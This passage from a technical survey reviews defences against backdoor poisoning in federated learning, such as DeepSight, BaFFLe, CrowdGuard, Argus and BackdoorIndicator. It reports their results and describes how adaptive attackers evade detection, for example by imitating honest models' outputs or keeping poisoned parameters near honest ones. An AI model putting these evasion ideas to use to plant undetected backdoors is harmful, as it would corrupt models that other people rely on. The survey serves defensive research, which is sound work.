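Training also changes the earlier layers of a real model, so the amounts added vary between inputs, and the server averages over many inputs. The average can still be erratic when scores are tiny. If the global model gives a label a score of 0.0001 and the local model gives it 0.001, the ratio is 10, although both scores are close to zero. In a model that chooses among 50,000 words, the average score is only 0.00002.

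#### Bias directions

The third measurement is the cosine distance between two clients' changes to the output layer's biases. If $\Delta b^k$ is the list of client *k*'s bias changes, one for each label, then

$$d_{kl} = 1 - \frac{\Delta b^k \cdot \Delta b^l}{\|\Delta b^k\|\,\|\Delta b^l\|}$$

The distance between clients with a similar mix of labels should be small. Like the energy shares, this distance doesn't depend on the size of an update, but the score ratios do. Doubling the raw changes in the example would make the third ratio four times the others instead of twice. Rieger and colleagues write that the ratios don't depend on size either, but their proofs don't cover them.

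### How DeepSight decides

The server uses the energy shares to flag suspicious clients, and all three measurements to group similar ones:

1. For each client, it counts the labels whose energy share is above a threshold. The threshold is 1% of the client's largest share, or 1/*P* of it if the model has fewer than 100 labels, where *P* is the number of labels.
2. It flags clients whose count is no more than half the median count.
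3. It runs HDBSCAN on the energy shares, on the bias distances and on the score ratios. It repeats the ratio test with three sets of random inputs and clusters each separately, which makes five clusterings in total.
4. It combines the five results and runs HDBSCAN again to get the final groups.
5. It accepts a group if fewer than a third of its members are flagged, and otherwise rejects the whole group.
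6. It clips the accepted updates to the median length of all the updates and averages them.

In the three-label example, the threshold is a third of the largest share. The malicious client has one label above it and the honest client has three. If the median count is three, the server flags any client with a count of 1.5 or less, which includes the malicious client.

To combine the clusterings in step 4, the server gives two clients a distance of 0 if a clustering puts them in the same group and 1 if it doesn't. It averages the distances from the three clusterings based on ratios, then averages the result with the distances from the other two clusterings. If two clients are together in every clustering except one of the three based on ratios, their ratio distance is 1/3 and their final distance is 1/9.

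Deciding by group can correct mistakes in the flags. The server keeps a wrongly flagged honest client if few others in its group are flagged, and rejects an unflagged attacker if enough others in its group are. The threshold is low, at one third, because Rieger and colleagues expected the server to be more likely to overlook a malicious model than to flag an honest one.

In the last round of training, the server averages each group separately, including the rejected groups, and gives each client the model for its own group. This should keep a backdoor away from honest clients even if the filter missed it, provided the clustering separated those clients from the attackers. The federation ends up with several models instead of one.

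### The original experiments

Rieger and colleagues tested DeepSight mainly on word prediction and on detecting attacks in network traffic from household devices. The word-prediction model had trained on Reddit posts for 5,000 rounds, with 100 clients per round, before ten malicious clients tried to add a backdoor. In the traffic tests, usually 25% of the clients were malicious and half of their data was poisoned. The backdoor was meant to hide the Mirai botnet's traffic.

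Without a defence, the Reddit attack succeeded 100% of the time. DeepSight reduced this to zero and left main-task accuracy at 22.6%, the same as without an attack. It rejected all ten malicious clients and no honest ones. FLGuard, an early version of FLAME, also stopped the backdoor, but only 20% of the clients it rejected were malicious, so it must have rejected about 39 honest clients along with the ten attackers.

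Across more than 20 kinds of household device, average attack success fell from 86% to zero. Average main-task accuracy, here the share of normal traffic that the model recognises as normal, hardly changed. However, accuracy fell from 100% to 87.5% for Google Home speakers and to 83.7% for one brand of light bulb. For that bulb, the detector would raise a false alarm on about one in six normal traffic samples, too many for it to be very useful.

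To separate the effects of filtering and clipping, Rieger and colleagues tried to hide between one and 13 phases of Mirai's activity with a single backdoor. The table shows the attack success rate, in per cent, after ten rounds, averaged over nine devices.

| Defence | 1 phase | 2 phases | 3 phases | 4 phases | 13 phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80.3 | 48.2 | 41.7 | 43.9 |
| Clipping only | 87.5 | 56.2 | 31.2 | 13.9 | 11.5 |
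| Filtering only | 0 | 7.4 | 41.5 | 30.4 | 42.9 |
| DeepSight | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.1 |

The filter stopped the simplest backdoor, which clipping barely affected. It did almost nothing against the most complex one, but that backdoor was harder to implant and clipping weakened it considerably. Lowering the share of poisoned data also made the attack harder to detect but weaker. At 5%, the filter missed all 25 malicious clients, but attack success was still zero.

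Rieger and colleagues argue that this leaves the attacker with a dilemma, because a strong backdoor gets caught and a weak one gets diluted. The second claim has less support than the first, because most of these attacks lasted 10 or 20 rounds, whereas Dai and colleagues found that attacks lasting hundreds of rounds usually succeeded against clipping. A weak backdoor that the filter misses might therefore build up over time. In a more encouraging test, a 150-round attack on CIFAR-10 using unusual images reached 53% without a defence and 7% with DeepSight, below the 11% for a clean model.

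In another CIFAR-10 test, with 20% of 100 clients malicious, DeepSight reduced attack success from 100% to zero. But exactly 80% of the accepted models were honest, so the filter rejected no models. Clipping or the separate averaging in the last round must have stopped the backdoor. The filter also missed every attacker for one of the household devices. In that case, Rieger and colleagues partly credit the separation of honest and malicious models.

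DeepSight also resisted several adaptive attackers. Some tried to avoid changing the output layer, since the energy shares and bias distances depend on it, but even their own local models failed to learn the backdoor. Others trained their models to imitate honest clients' score ratios. This evaded the random-input test, but the other measurements still detected them.

Later tests of DeepSight were less favourable. Fang and Chen (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, found the clustering so unstable on non-IID data that DeepSight often did no better than plain averaging. In tests by Dou and colleagues, its accuracy at telling malicious clients from honest ones ranged from 72% to 94%, depending on how skewed the data was.

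### Does the random-input test help?

The original experiments don't show that DeepSight needs the random inputs. Rieger and colleagues ran 20 tests in which they replaced the filter with one of its parts. When that part was a clustering, the server treated everything outside the main group as malicious.

Clustering by score ratios caught all the attackers in 11 of the 20 tests and none in four. Clustering by energy shares caught every attacker in all 20, as did the complete filter. In these tests, energy shares, which are measured without any inputs, were enough to find the attackers.

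The score ratios failed completely on the Reddit data. Users write about such different things that the honest models were spread out, while the malicious models were very similar and formed the largest group. The server therefore treated the malicious models as the honest majority.

The random inputs might still help by protecting honest clients. The 20 tests measured only recall, so clustering by energy shares may have rejected many honest clients along with the attackers, and also using the score ratios could have saved some of them. Testing this would require removing the score ratios from the complete filter and measuring its precision.

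Computing the ratios also takes most of the processing time. With 100 Reddit models of 20 million parameters each, the filtering and averaging took about six minutes, including 5.7 minutes for the random-input test. The server could save time by running the models in parallel.

### When honest clients have few labels

DeepSight's flags depend on honest clients having more varied labels than malicious ones, which isn't always true. A phone that learns to recognise its owner's face may have examples of only one label. If an attacker with the same kind of data adds poisoned examples, the malicious client can have two labels while honest clients have one.

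Rieger and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by giving each of 100 clients images from only one class, with 20% of the clients malicious. The filter rejected no clients, malicious or honest, because the median count was low and no client's count fell below half of it. Attack success was still zero, compared with 100% without a defence, and main-task accuracy was 91.9%, just below the 92.2% without an attack.

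*FLAME* (2021) reports the same pattern on very skewed data. FLAME's filter failed to detect the malicious models, but the attack success rate remained at 0%. In both cases the later steps stopped one particular attack, so these results are not evidence that the filter works.

DeepSight probably has more difficulty with a mix of general and specialised clients. If most hospitals treat all kinds of patients and a few treat only one disease, the specialists' label counts will be far below the median, and the server will flag them. Their models are also likely to resemble one another and form a separate group, which the server would then reject entirely. The single-label test doesn't cover this case, because all its honest clients were equally specialised.

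### DifFense: searching for inputs that divide the models

Random inputs are easy to produce, but most of them show little difference between an honest model and a malicious one. DifFense instead starts with a few real images and alters them until the clients' models disagree. *Backdoor Defense in Federated Learning Using Differential Testing and Outlier Detection* (Kim, Chen and Koushanfar, 2022) adapts the idea from software testing, where engineers look for inputs that make supposedly equivalent programs behave differently.

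The server runs all the local models on a batch of images from one class and splits the models into two groups according to their average scores. It then calculates how to change the pixels so that the centres of the two groups move further apart. After 20 such steps, each model in the smaller group gets a suspicion score equal to the distance between the centres, and each model in the larger group gets a score of twice that group's spread. The server repeats this for every class of image it has, averages each model's suspicion scores, and looks for outliers.

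Kim and colleagues tested DifFense with 50 clients, of which one to three were malicious, and drew ten clients per round. On CIFAR-10, they tried to make the model label cars with certain features as planes. They recorded the highest attack success rate once the model had reached 85% accuracy:

| Malicious clients | No defence | Multi-Krum | Median | DifFense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 34.8 | 45.9 | 10.5 |
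| 2 | 99.9 | 96.8 | 94.5 | 11.9 |
| 3 | 100 | 98.8 | 96.8 | 15.5 |

DifFense caught every malicious update. With one malicious client, it also rejected 6.7% of honest updates. Because a single attacker takes part in only a fifth of the rounds, DifFense rejected about three honest updates for each malicious one. The data were only mildly skewed (Dirichlet α of 0.9).

#### The outlier rule

The server measures how far each model's suspicion score is from the median. For models that are further away than usual, it divides this distance by a weighted average of typical distances and rejects the model if the result is above 3. This has an odd consequence when all the images come from one class. Every model then has one of only two scores. If the smaller group contains a share *s* of the models and its score differs from the median by *q*, the rule reduces to

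$$\frac{q}{s\,q} = \frac{1}{s} > 3$$

The difference *q* cancels out, so the server rejects any group with less than a third of the models, however small *q* is. The grouping step always produces two groups, so the server will often reject some models even when every client is honest.

The published error rates fit this. With one malicious client among 50, about 80% of rounds contain no attacker. If the server rejected one honest client out of ten in each of those rounds, it would reject about 8% of honest updates overall. Kim and colleagues report that 8.9% of honest updates were rejected with images from a single class, and 4.4% with images from all ten classes, where the averaged scores can take more values.

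Two standard versions of the outlier rule did much worse. One rejected 23% of honest updates, and the other missed every attacker. Performance therefore depends heavily on the choice of rule, and Kim and colleagues developed theirs on the same kind of attack they used to evaluate it.

#### What the server needs

DifFense needs about 20 real images, which can all come from the same class. Using 50 or 100 didn't improve the results. Kim and colleagues say the server doesn't need to see the clients' parameters, as long as it can send inputs to each local model and receive the outputs.

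This is less compatible with privacy than it sounds. To alter the images, the server needs to know how each pixel affects each model's scores, which it can't read directly from the outputs. It could estimate these effects with many extra queries, but under secure aggregation it would have no individual models to query.

### AGSD: testing for overconfidence

In *Adversarially Guided Stateful Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Deep Learning*, Ali, Nepal and colleagues (2024) present AGSD, a defence that makes small changes to images, calculated to make a model mislabel them. A clean model's mistakes should be spread over many labels, but they found that a backdoored model tends to give the attacker's label, with unusually high confidence.

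Each round has four stages:

1. The server rescales all the updates to their median length and averages them into a provisional global model.
2. It clusters the clients into two groups by comparing their updates with both the previous global model and the provisional one.
3. It alters about 50 images so that the provisional model makes mistakes on them, and runs every local model on the results. It then keeps the group whose models look more trustworthy.
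4. Within that group, it accepts only clients with a good record from earlier rounds.

The trust score in stage 3 rises with the spread of a client's predicted labels, $\sigma_k$, and falls with its model's confidence, $\eta_k$:

$$\gamma_k = \operatorname{softmax}_k(\sigma) - e^{-W}\operatorname{softmax}_k(\eta)$$

The softmax puts all the clients' values on a common scale. *W* is the gap between the highest and lowest rescaled spreads, divided by the gap between the average and the lowest. Ali and colleagues intended *W* to approach zero when all the spreads are similar, so that confidence would count fully. But the highest spread is never below the average, so *W* is at least 1 and the weight on confidence never exceeds about 0.37. AGSD therefore relies mainly on the spread of the labels.

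Choosing a group by its behaviour rather than its size can work even when attackers are the majority in a round. Ali and colleagues made 45 of 100 clients malicious and drew ten at random per round, so attackers outnumbered honest clients in about a quarter of rounds. DeepSight and most of the other existing defences failed under these conditions. Against AGSD, four attacks on three image datasets had success rates of at most 9%, and main-task accuracy was within five percentage points of the best defence's.

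The client records help when the behavioural test is wrong. A client gains credit when the server selects its group and loses credit when it doesn't, with larger losses for less trustworthy models. Malicious clients could try to build a good record before attacking. In one test they behaved honestly for 30 rounds first, but the server detected the change in their outputs and their records got worse. The method works only if the server can recognise the same client across rounds.

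Some of the tests against adaptive attackers give only limited evidence that AGSD works. When malicious clients trained their models to resist the altered images, the attack never succeeded against AGSD, but it succeeded only 20% of the time without a defence. A better test used attackers who kept their parameters close to those of an honest model. Their attack succeeded every time without a defence and at most 1% of the time against AGSD.

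AGSD works less well on skewed data. Ali and colleagues trained a model to recognise traffic signs and increased the fraction of each class that went to one group of clients. At a fraction of 0.7, accuracy was 9% with AGSD, compared with 91% without a defence. The backdoor succeeded only 2% of the time, but a model this inaccurate would be useless. In the same test, FLAME kept accuracy at 92%, but the backdoor succeeded 96% of the time.

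The server may not need images from the federation's own task. Ali and colleagues also tested the traffic-sign models with unrelated photos from CIFAR-10, which worked about as well as real traffic signs in the main experiments. The photos were less reliable on skewed data. At a fraction of 0.5, accuracy was 87% with traffic signs and 37% with the photos, and at 0.7 the backdoor succeeded 45% of the time with the photos.

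More recent work also treats the shortage of server data as a problem. *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* (2026) proposes a defence that tests each client's model on clean, labelled examples and compares the resulting changes in its errors. It warns that fewer examples can weaken this kind of defence. BaFFLe and CrowdGuard do not need server data because clients test the models on their own data.

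## BaFFLe and CrowdGuard: testing models on clients' own data

BaFFLe and CrowdGuard are dynamic defences in which the clients run the tests. Together, the clients hold many real, labelled examples, most of which an attacker has never seen. In BaFFLe, a group of clients checks each new global model and votes on whether to keep it, while CrowdGuard has the clients check every local model before the server combines the models.

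Both defences caught nearly every attack in their designers' tests, but backdoors got past each in later tests by other teams. CrowdGuard also needs special hardware to stop clients from copying one another's models. A 2026 defence called Argus applies a similar idea to networks without a server, where clients check their neighbours' models.

### How BaFFLe tests the global model

Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020) designed *BaFFLe* to work with secure aggregation, so its tests use only global models. They expect honest training to change the model's errors slightly between rounds, and a new backdoor to raise the error rate for one or a few classes.

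After the server has combined the updates, each round continues as follows:

1. The server picks ten clients at random and sends them the new global model and the last 21 that it accepted.
2. Each tester runs the models on its own data. For every class, it counts the examples of that class that a model gets wrong, and the examples of other classes that the model wrongly puts there.
3. It works out how these error rates changed from each model to the next.
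4. It votes to reject the new model if the latest change is unusual compared with the earlier ones.
5. If at least five testers vote to reject, the server discards the new model and returns to the previous one.

Let $e_y(w)$ be the share of a tester's examples that belong to class *y* and that model *w* gets wrong, and let $f_y(w)$ be the share that the model wrongly assigns to *y*. The changes are then

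$$v_y = e_y(w_t) - e_y(w_{t+1}), \qquad u_y = f_y(w_t) - f_y(w_{t+1})$$

With ten classes, each new model produces a list of 20 numbers. If a tester has 200 photos, and the old model mislabels two of the cars while the new one mislabels five, the car error rises from 1% to 2.5%, so $v_{\text{car}}$ is −1.5 percentage points. That would stand out if the car error had changed by at most half a point in each recent round.

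To judge whether a list is unusual, the tester calculates its local outlier factor, which compares the density of points around the list with the density around its nearest neighbours. A value near 1 is normal, and a higher value means the list is more isolated. The tester votes to reject the new model if the factor is above the average for the last five accepted models.

#### Dishonest votes

A malicious tester can vote to keep a poisoned model or to reject a clean one. If *L* of the *n* testers lie and the honest ones never make mistakes, the number of votes needed for rejection, *q*, has to satisfy

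$$L < q \le n - L$$

If the left side holds, the liars cannot reject a clean model on their own. The right side means there are enough honest testers to reject a poisoned model without the liars' votes. With ten testers and a quorum of five, the server can tolerate four liars.

Even honest testers make mistakes, because some have too little data on the affected classes. In the hardest tests, up to half of them missed a poisoned model. Andreina and colleagues calculate that BaFFLe could then still tolerate three liars out of ten, but their calculation requires only that correct honest votes outnumber the liars, not that they reach the five needed to reject a model. If one tester lies and about half of the other nine miss the backdoor, only four or five correct votes remain, so a single liar could get the poisoned model accepted. The experiments included no lying testers.

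A few dishonest clients could rarely block training by themselves. If 10 of 100 clients are dishonest, the server picks five or more of them as testers in fewer than one round in a thousand. If 30 are dishonest, this happens in about one round in seven.

### BaFFLe's results

Andreina and colleagues used 100 clients for CIFAR-10 and 3,550 for FEMNIST, with ten training in each round and mildly skewed data (Dirichlet α of 0.9). In the main tests, a single malicious client attacked an already well-trained model by enlarging its update to replace the global model in one round. The CIFAR-10 backdoor made the model label cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds. On FEMNIST, the attacker changed the label of an entire class.

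A false positive is a clean global model that BaFFLe rejects, and a false negative is a poisoned one that it accepts. The table gives both rates, in per cent, for tests in which only clients voted and the quorum was five. The ranges cover three ways of dividing the data between the clients and the server.

| Earlier changes compared | CIFAR-10 false positives | CIFAR-10 false negatives | FEMNIST false positives | FEMNIST false negatives |
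|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7–2.1 | 0–10 | 0 | 100 |
| 20 | 2.1–2.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 0–2.1 | 20–60 | 0 | 0–10 |

With 20 earlier changes, BaFFLe caught every attack and rejected few clean models. But the rates are averages over five runs with only three poisoned updates each, so a false-negative rate of zero is based on at most 15 attacks. Andreina and colleagues also chose 20 because it did best in these same tests. With 10, BaFFLe missed every attack on FEMNIST, and an operator with a new task wouldn't know in advance which value to use.

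BaFFLe also did well when training started from scratch. Early models change too much between rounds for the comparison to work, so BaFFLe started after about 500 rounds. It then missed only one poisoned update, on FEMNIST. Two backdoors inserted before BaFFLe started had no lasting effect, because further training quickly removed them from the immature model.

### Can a backdoor leave ordinary predictions unchanged?

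BaFFLe can detect a backdoor only by its side effects on ordinary inputs. *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* and the CrowdGuard paper both object that a careful attacker can make the malicious model perform as well as an honest one on the test data.

An attacker who knows about BaFFLe could test models on their own data and submit only those that pass. Andreina and colleagues anticipated this and argue that such models may still fail on honest clients' data, which is varied and which the attacker has never seen. They tested BaFFLe against attackers who used this strategy. When the clients and server both voted, BaFFLe caught all of these models. When only the clients voted, it missed 11% in one of the three data splits, and when only the server voted, it missed a third in two of them.

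This is some evidence for the reply, but these attacks were fairly conspicuous. Replacing the whole global model in one round is likely to disturb predictions unrelated to the backdoor. An attacker who made smaller changes over many rounds might cause smaller side effects, and BaFFLe would judge each new model partly against the poisoned ones it had already accepted. The FEMNIST attack, which all the testers noticed, is an even weaker test because relabelling an entire class causes errors on ordinary examples of that class.

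CrowdGuard later tested BaFFLe against an attack that keeps the malicious model close to an honest one, and the backdoor succeeded 80% of the time. The test wasn't independent, since CrowdGuard proposes a rival defense. It also started BaFFLe at round 100, followed by 30 attack-free rounds for BaFFLe to build its history. The model was probably still changing quickly at that stage, which doesn't suit BaFFLe. Even so, the objection seems largely right. Testing on data the attacker hasn't seen makes the attack harder, but a backdoor still doesn't have to cause errors on clean inputs.

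Rolling back a whole round also discards the honest clients' work along with the attacker's. If 10 of 100 clients are malicious, ten clients train in each round and the attackers strike at every opportunity, a server that detects every attack would discard about two thirds of the rounds without being able to tell which clients to exclude.

### How CrowdGuard compares hidden layers

*CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2022) looks inside the models instead of at their final predictions. The team presented it at NDSS in 2024. Rieger also led the work on DeepSight.

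A neural network passes each input through a series of layers, and only the last one gives the prediction. Rieger and colleagues argue that adding a backdoor must change how some neurons in the earlier layers behave, even if the attacker keeps the predictions on clean inputs the same. CrowdGuard therefore compares the outputs of every layer, since an attacker could hide the changes in any layer left unchecked.

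This is plausible but not guaranteed, because the testers still use inputs without the trigger, and a backdoor could in principle rely on neurons that stay inactive until the trigger appears.

#### Building the comparison

Each tester runs the global model and all the local models on its own data. For input *x*, let $d_{m,l}(x)$ be the distance between the outputs of layer *l* in local model *m* and in the global model. Tester *k* divides this by the same distance for its own local model, which it knows to be honest, and exaggerates the result:

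$$r = \frac{d_{m,l}(x)}{d_{k,l}(x)}, \qquad s = \operatorname{sgn}(r-1)\,(r-1)^2$$

If the tester's own distance is 0.20, a model with a distance of 0.22 has a ratio of 1.1 and scores 0.01. A model with a distance of 0.40 has a ratio of 2 and scores 1. The second model's distance is less than twice the first's, but its score is 100 times as high.

The tester averages the scores separately for each label, because inputs with the same label take similar paths through the network. It runs the calculation once with cosine distance and once with Euclidean (straight-line) distance, to detect changes in the direction or length of a layer's output.

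#### Pruning the models

The tester next reduces each model's scores to a single number with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models. The tester assumes that the median model is honest, because most clients are. If all the models are honest, the values above the median should be spread out much like those below it.

Three statistical tests compare the two sides by their average distance from the median, their variance and their overall distribution. Two more rules look for isolated outliers. If any of the five finds a problem, the tester splits the models into two clusters, rejects the smaller one and repeats the tests on the rest. It stops when nothing looks unusual or when it has rejected almost half the models. Repetition helps when attackers plant different backdoors, because a single split might not separate the backdoored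 models from the honest ones.

Rieger and colleagues set CrowdGuard's significance level at 0.01 instead of the usual 0.05. This makes each test less likely to find a significant difference, although they say it makes CrowdGuard more sensitive.

#### Filtering the votes

Every tester sends the server a list of votes, one for each local model. A simple majority vote could easily fail when nearly half the testers are malicious. With 11 honest testers and nine malicious ones who vote to keep a backdoored model, rejecting it takes all 11 honest votes, so the server would accept the model if one honest tester made a mistake.

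CrowdGuard's server first clusters the testers' lists of votes into two groups and discards the smaller, which removes testers whose votes are very different from the majority's. It then adopts the most common complete list in the remaining group. When Rieger and colleagues had the attackers vote to accept every model and added one missed detection by an honest tester, majority voting detected 88.9% of malicious models. With two missed detections, it detected 77.8%. CrowdGuard's method detected all of them in both cases.

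The second stage relies on many honest testers agreeing about every model. If each tester made a different mistake, the correct list might not be the most common, even though most votes on each model were right.

### Secure enclaves

Sending every client's model to every other client would normally be a serious privacy risk, so CrowdGuard tests the models inside secure enclaves. These are protected areas of a processor, such as Intel's SGX, that isolate a program and its memory from the rest of the machine, so even the machine's owner can't read the models.

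Before sending a model to an enclave, the server requests cryptographic proof of which program the enclave is running, a step called remote attestation. Clients check the server in the same way, because it also receives and combines the local models inside an enclave, where its operator can't see individual models. Unlike BaFFLe, CrowdGuard can therefore inspect each client's model while keeping it private.

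The enclave guarantees that a tester runs the right program, but not that it uses genuine data. A malicious client can influence its enclave's votes by feeding it doctored examples, so the server still has to filter the votes.

Enclaves also aren't perfectly secure. Researchers have extracted data from them by observing side effects such as memory access. Rieger and colleagues note that existing attacks of this kind leak less than 100 bytes per second. At that rate, copying a 10 MB model would take more than a day. But cryptographic keys are much shorter, and a stolen key could expose every model sent to the enclave. CrowdGuard's security analysis assumes this doesn't happen.

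### CrowdGuard's results

The standard test used CIFAR-10 and 20 clients, nine of them malicious. Without a defence, the backdoor succeeded 80% of the time. CrowdGuard reduced this to zero and kept main-task accuracy at 62.0%, the same as without an attack. It rejected every malicious model and no honest ones.

Rieger and colleagues then varied the skew of the data, the type of backdoor, the share of poisoned examples and the share of malicious clients, up to 49 out of 100. Detection was perfect nearly every time. It was also perfect when each of ten clients had images from a different class, although DeepSight's filter failed on this kind of data.

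The only exception was the first round of training from a random starting point. The paper says CrowdGuard accepted every model in that round, but its results table implies that CrowdGuard rejected them all. Either way, the backdoor didn't work, and detection was perfect from the next round onwards.

Some attackers trained their models to stay close to the global model or to imitate the hidden-layer outputs of an honest one. CrowdGuard still caught them all, which Rieger and colleagues think is mainly because the attackers had no access to other clients' data. But the main comparison with other defences covered a single round, and Neves later found that CrowdGuard could fail over a longer period. With three persistent attackers over 300 rounds on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate ranged from 28% to 100% and exceeded 60% in eleven of the twelve reported results.

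Checking 20 models took each client 29.5 seconds on average inside an SGX enclave. Running the models took about two thirds of that time. The same work took 18.1 seconds on the processor without an enclave, and 12.8 seconds with a graphics card. These figures come from a powerful server, so a small clinic's computer would probably be slower.

### Argus: asking the neighbours

BaFFLe needs a server to count votes, and CrowdGuard needs one to distribute and combine the models. *Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) introduces Argus for networks in which clients exchange models directly with their neighbours. If an attacker sends a poisoned model to several neighbours, those neighbours can compare what they find in it.

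Each client starts by trying to reconstruct a trigger. For every class, it searches for a small patch that makes a neighbour's model assign other images to that class. The client needs only one test image for each class it has. If a patch works on more than half the images, the client treats the model as suspicious.

Skewed data causes many false alarms at this point. A client that trains mostly on cats will send a model that readily labels things as cats, and a neighbour may find a patch that seems to trigger that label. The neighbour therefore asks the sender's other neighbours which patches they found. If the model has a real backdoor, their patches should have a similar shape and position, because they are all reconstructing the same trigger. Patches from false alarms should look random.

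By default, one neighbour with a similar enough patch is enough to reject the model. Biswas and colleagues set the required similarity before training by simulating pairs of random patches and choosing a value that only 1% of pairs exceed.

Argus also keeps track of repeat offenders. After two rejections in a row, a client suspends the neighbour, and one more rejection in the next three rounds makes the exclusion permanent. If a client rejects a neighbour's model with probability *p* in each round, independently, the chance of this happening over a given five rounds is

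$$p^2\left(1-(1-p)^3\right)$$

On CIFAR-10, clients rejected malicious models about 80% of the time and honest ones 1.1% of the time. The formula gives 63% for an attacker and about four in a million for an honest client.

#### Results

The main tests used 16 clients, each with three neighbours. Two of the clients were malicious, and they protected each other during the checks and tried to frame honest clients. The table gives attack success followed by main-task accuracy, in per cent. The CIFAR-10 data was highly skewed across clients (Dirichlet α of 0.25).

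| Defence | CIFAR-10 | FEMNIST | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 78.0 / 35.3 | 99.8 / 69.4 | 46.9 / 28.3 |
| Clipping | 29.3 / 31.0 | 57.7 / 68.0 | 9.4 / 20.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 17.8 / 41.5 | 0 / 73.2 | 0 / 37.3 |
| Argus | 6.9 / 45.6 | 0 / 72.8 | 0 / 43.3 |
| Perfect filter | 0.1 / 48.4 | 0 / 73.5 | 0 / 48.2 |

On the skewed CIFAR-10 data, clients rejected 82% of all models when they relied only on their own searches, compared with 14% when they asked their neighbours for confirmation. Without confirmation, attack success was close to zero, but accuracy was 13 percentage points lower than with the perfect filter.

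False alarms remained common on FEMNIST. Across eight trigger shapes, clients rejected between 27% and 40% of honest models, although accuracy hardly suffered.

Argus works less well when a client can't find enough honest witnesses. Biswas and colleagues placed two attackers side by side on a ring, where every client has two neighbours. The two honest clients next to the attackers had no reliable witness to ask, and attack success reached 48.5% for them, compared with an average of 5.7% for the rest. In a separate test with eight fully connected clients, four of them malicious, Argus required three confirmations. It caught only 16% of malicious models, and attack success was 26%.

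Attackers who moved the trigger to a new position every round did little better against Argus, succeeding 1.7% of the time. Even without a defence, their attack succeeded only 49.7% of the time, so moving the trigger also weakened the backdoor.

Argus searches for small patches, so it isn't designed to find semantic backdoors, which BaFFLe and CrowdGuard were both designed to handle.

### What clients' data adds, and what it costs

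In BaFFLe's experiments on CIFAR-10, the server wrongly rejected 11% to 19% of clean models when it tested alone, compared with 2% to 3% when ten clients voted. But the clients' data may not be the main reason for the difference. In one version, the server held 10% of all the data, about as much as ten clients combined, and still rejected 11% of clean models. Much of the improvement probably came from requiring five tests to agree. Splitting the server's data into ten parts and counting the result on each part as one vote would show how much the variety of clients' data adds.

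The loss of privacy depends on which models the clients test. BaFFLe's testers receive only global models, which the server sends to clients for training anyway. Argus adds little exposure because neighbours already exchange their models, so its clients start with less privacy than under secure aggregation. In CrowdGuard, every local model goes to every tester, and confidentiality depends on the enclaves.

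BaFFLe's testers download about 200 MB per round, for 20 models of 10 MB each. Andreina and colleagues estimate that compression could cut this to 20 MB, and a client that took part recently needs only the models it missed. Argus hardly increases network traffic, but its search for triggers makes each round 3.7 to 9 times as long. The search is slower with more classes, and the largest slowdown was on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

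The number of tests in CrowdGuard grows with the square of the number of clients, because every client tests every client's model. With 20 clients there are 400 tests per round, and with 100 there are 10,000. At the measured speed, each of the 100 clients would need about two and a half minutes to run its 100 tests. That may be acceptable for a group of hospitals with data centres, but phones have less computing power, and their manufacturers usually control access to the enclaves.

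A larger federation could have only some of its clients test models. Rieger and colleagues calculate that with 50 testers drawn from 1,000 clients, the chance of a malicious majority among the testers is negligible if few clients are malicious. If 49% of clients are malicious, however, the testers would often lack the honest majority that CrowdGuard's vote filter depends on.

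## BackdoorIndicator: planting a test task in the global model

BackdoorIndicator is a dynamic defence in which the server trains the global model on a small extra task before each round. The task is to give certain labels to images unrelated to the clients' data. Honest training tends to erase the task, while training a backdoor can preserve part of it, so the server rejects any returned model that still does part of the task too well. Li and Dai (2024) designed the method for servers that have no data like the clients'. Unlike BaFFLe and CrowdGuard, it doesn't require clients to run tests.

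In later tests, BackdoorIndicator caught most malicious updates in most settings, but it also rejected many honest ones and did poorly against some attacks that began early in training. Two defences from 2025 build on the idea. *Coward* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025), from a separate team, reverses the test and rejects clients whose models lose the planted task. *TrojanDam*, by BackdoorIndicator's two designers and others, also plants a task but leaves out the test.

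### Why a backdoor can protect the planted task

Li and Dai first experimented with a single CIFAR-10 classifier, without any clients. They trained it to mislabel cars in front of striped walls, then stopped and trained it to respond to a pixel pattern instead. When the two backdoors had the same target label, adding the second helped keep the first one working.

According to BackdoorIndicator, a backdoor's inputs are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike ordinary examples of the target class. A car labelled "bird" looks nothing like a real bird, so the model has to learn to label some unusual inputs as birds. If the server has already trained it to label some handwritten letters as birds, the attacker's training reinforces that association. Honest clients have no letters in their data, and their training gradually overwrites it.

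Li, Gu and colleagues found that a second backdoor with a different target label weakens the first one faster than ordinary training does. The server doesn't know which label the attacker has chosen, so it has to plant images under every label.

### A round of BackdoorIndicator

Each round has five steps:

1. The server takes a set of unrelated images and gives each one a random label from the clients' task.
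2. It trains the global model on these images and sends the result to the chosen clients.
3. The clients train as usual and return their local models.
4. The server runs every local model on the planted images and measures its accuracy separately for each label.
5. It rejects any model whose accuracy on at least one label is above a threshold, and averages the rest.

If $P_y$ is the set of images planted with label *y*, client *k*'s accuracy on that label is

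$$a_{k,y} = \frac{\#\{x \in P_y : \text{model } k \text{ labels } x \text{ as } y\}}{\#P_y}$$

The server rejects client *k* if the largest of these accuracies exceeds the threshold, which was 95% in tests by Li and colleagues. It also treats the label with the highest accuracy as the attacker's target.

The table below shows invented accuracies, in per cent, for five clients and three labels. Client D is malicious and wants the model to label triggered images as birds.

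| Client | Bird | Car | Ship | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 35 | 29 | 35 |
| B | 52 | 21 | 30 | 34 |
| C | 18 | 47 | 38 | 34 |
| D | 98 | 1 | 3 | 34 |
| E | 2 | 1 | 97 | 33 |

With a threshold of 95%, the server rejects D and E. E is honest, but it trained almost entirely on ships, so its model classifies nearly every unfamiliar image as a ship. Recall is therefore 100% and precision is 50%. The averages are almost identical, so a test of overall accuracy would not detect D.

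The averages are close because the planted labels are random. A model that has completely lost the planted task will give each group of images the same mix of labels. If it labels 97% of unfamiliar images as ships, it will score 97% on the images planted as ships and close to zero on the rest. A high score can therefore mean that the model has kept the planted task or just that it favours one label for unfamiliar images, and the decision rule doesn't distinguish between these cases.

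### Batch normalisation

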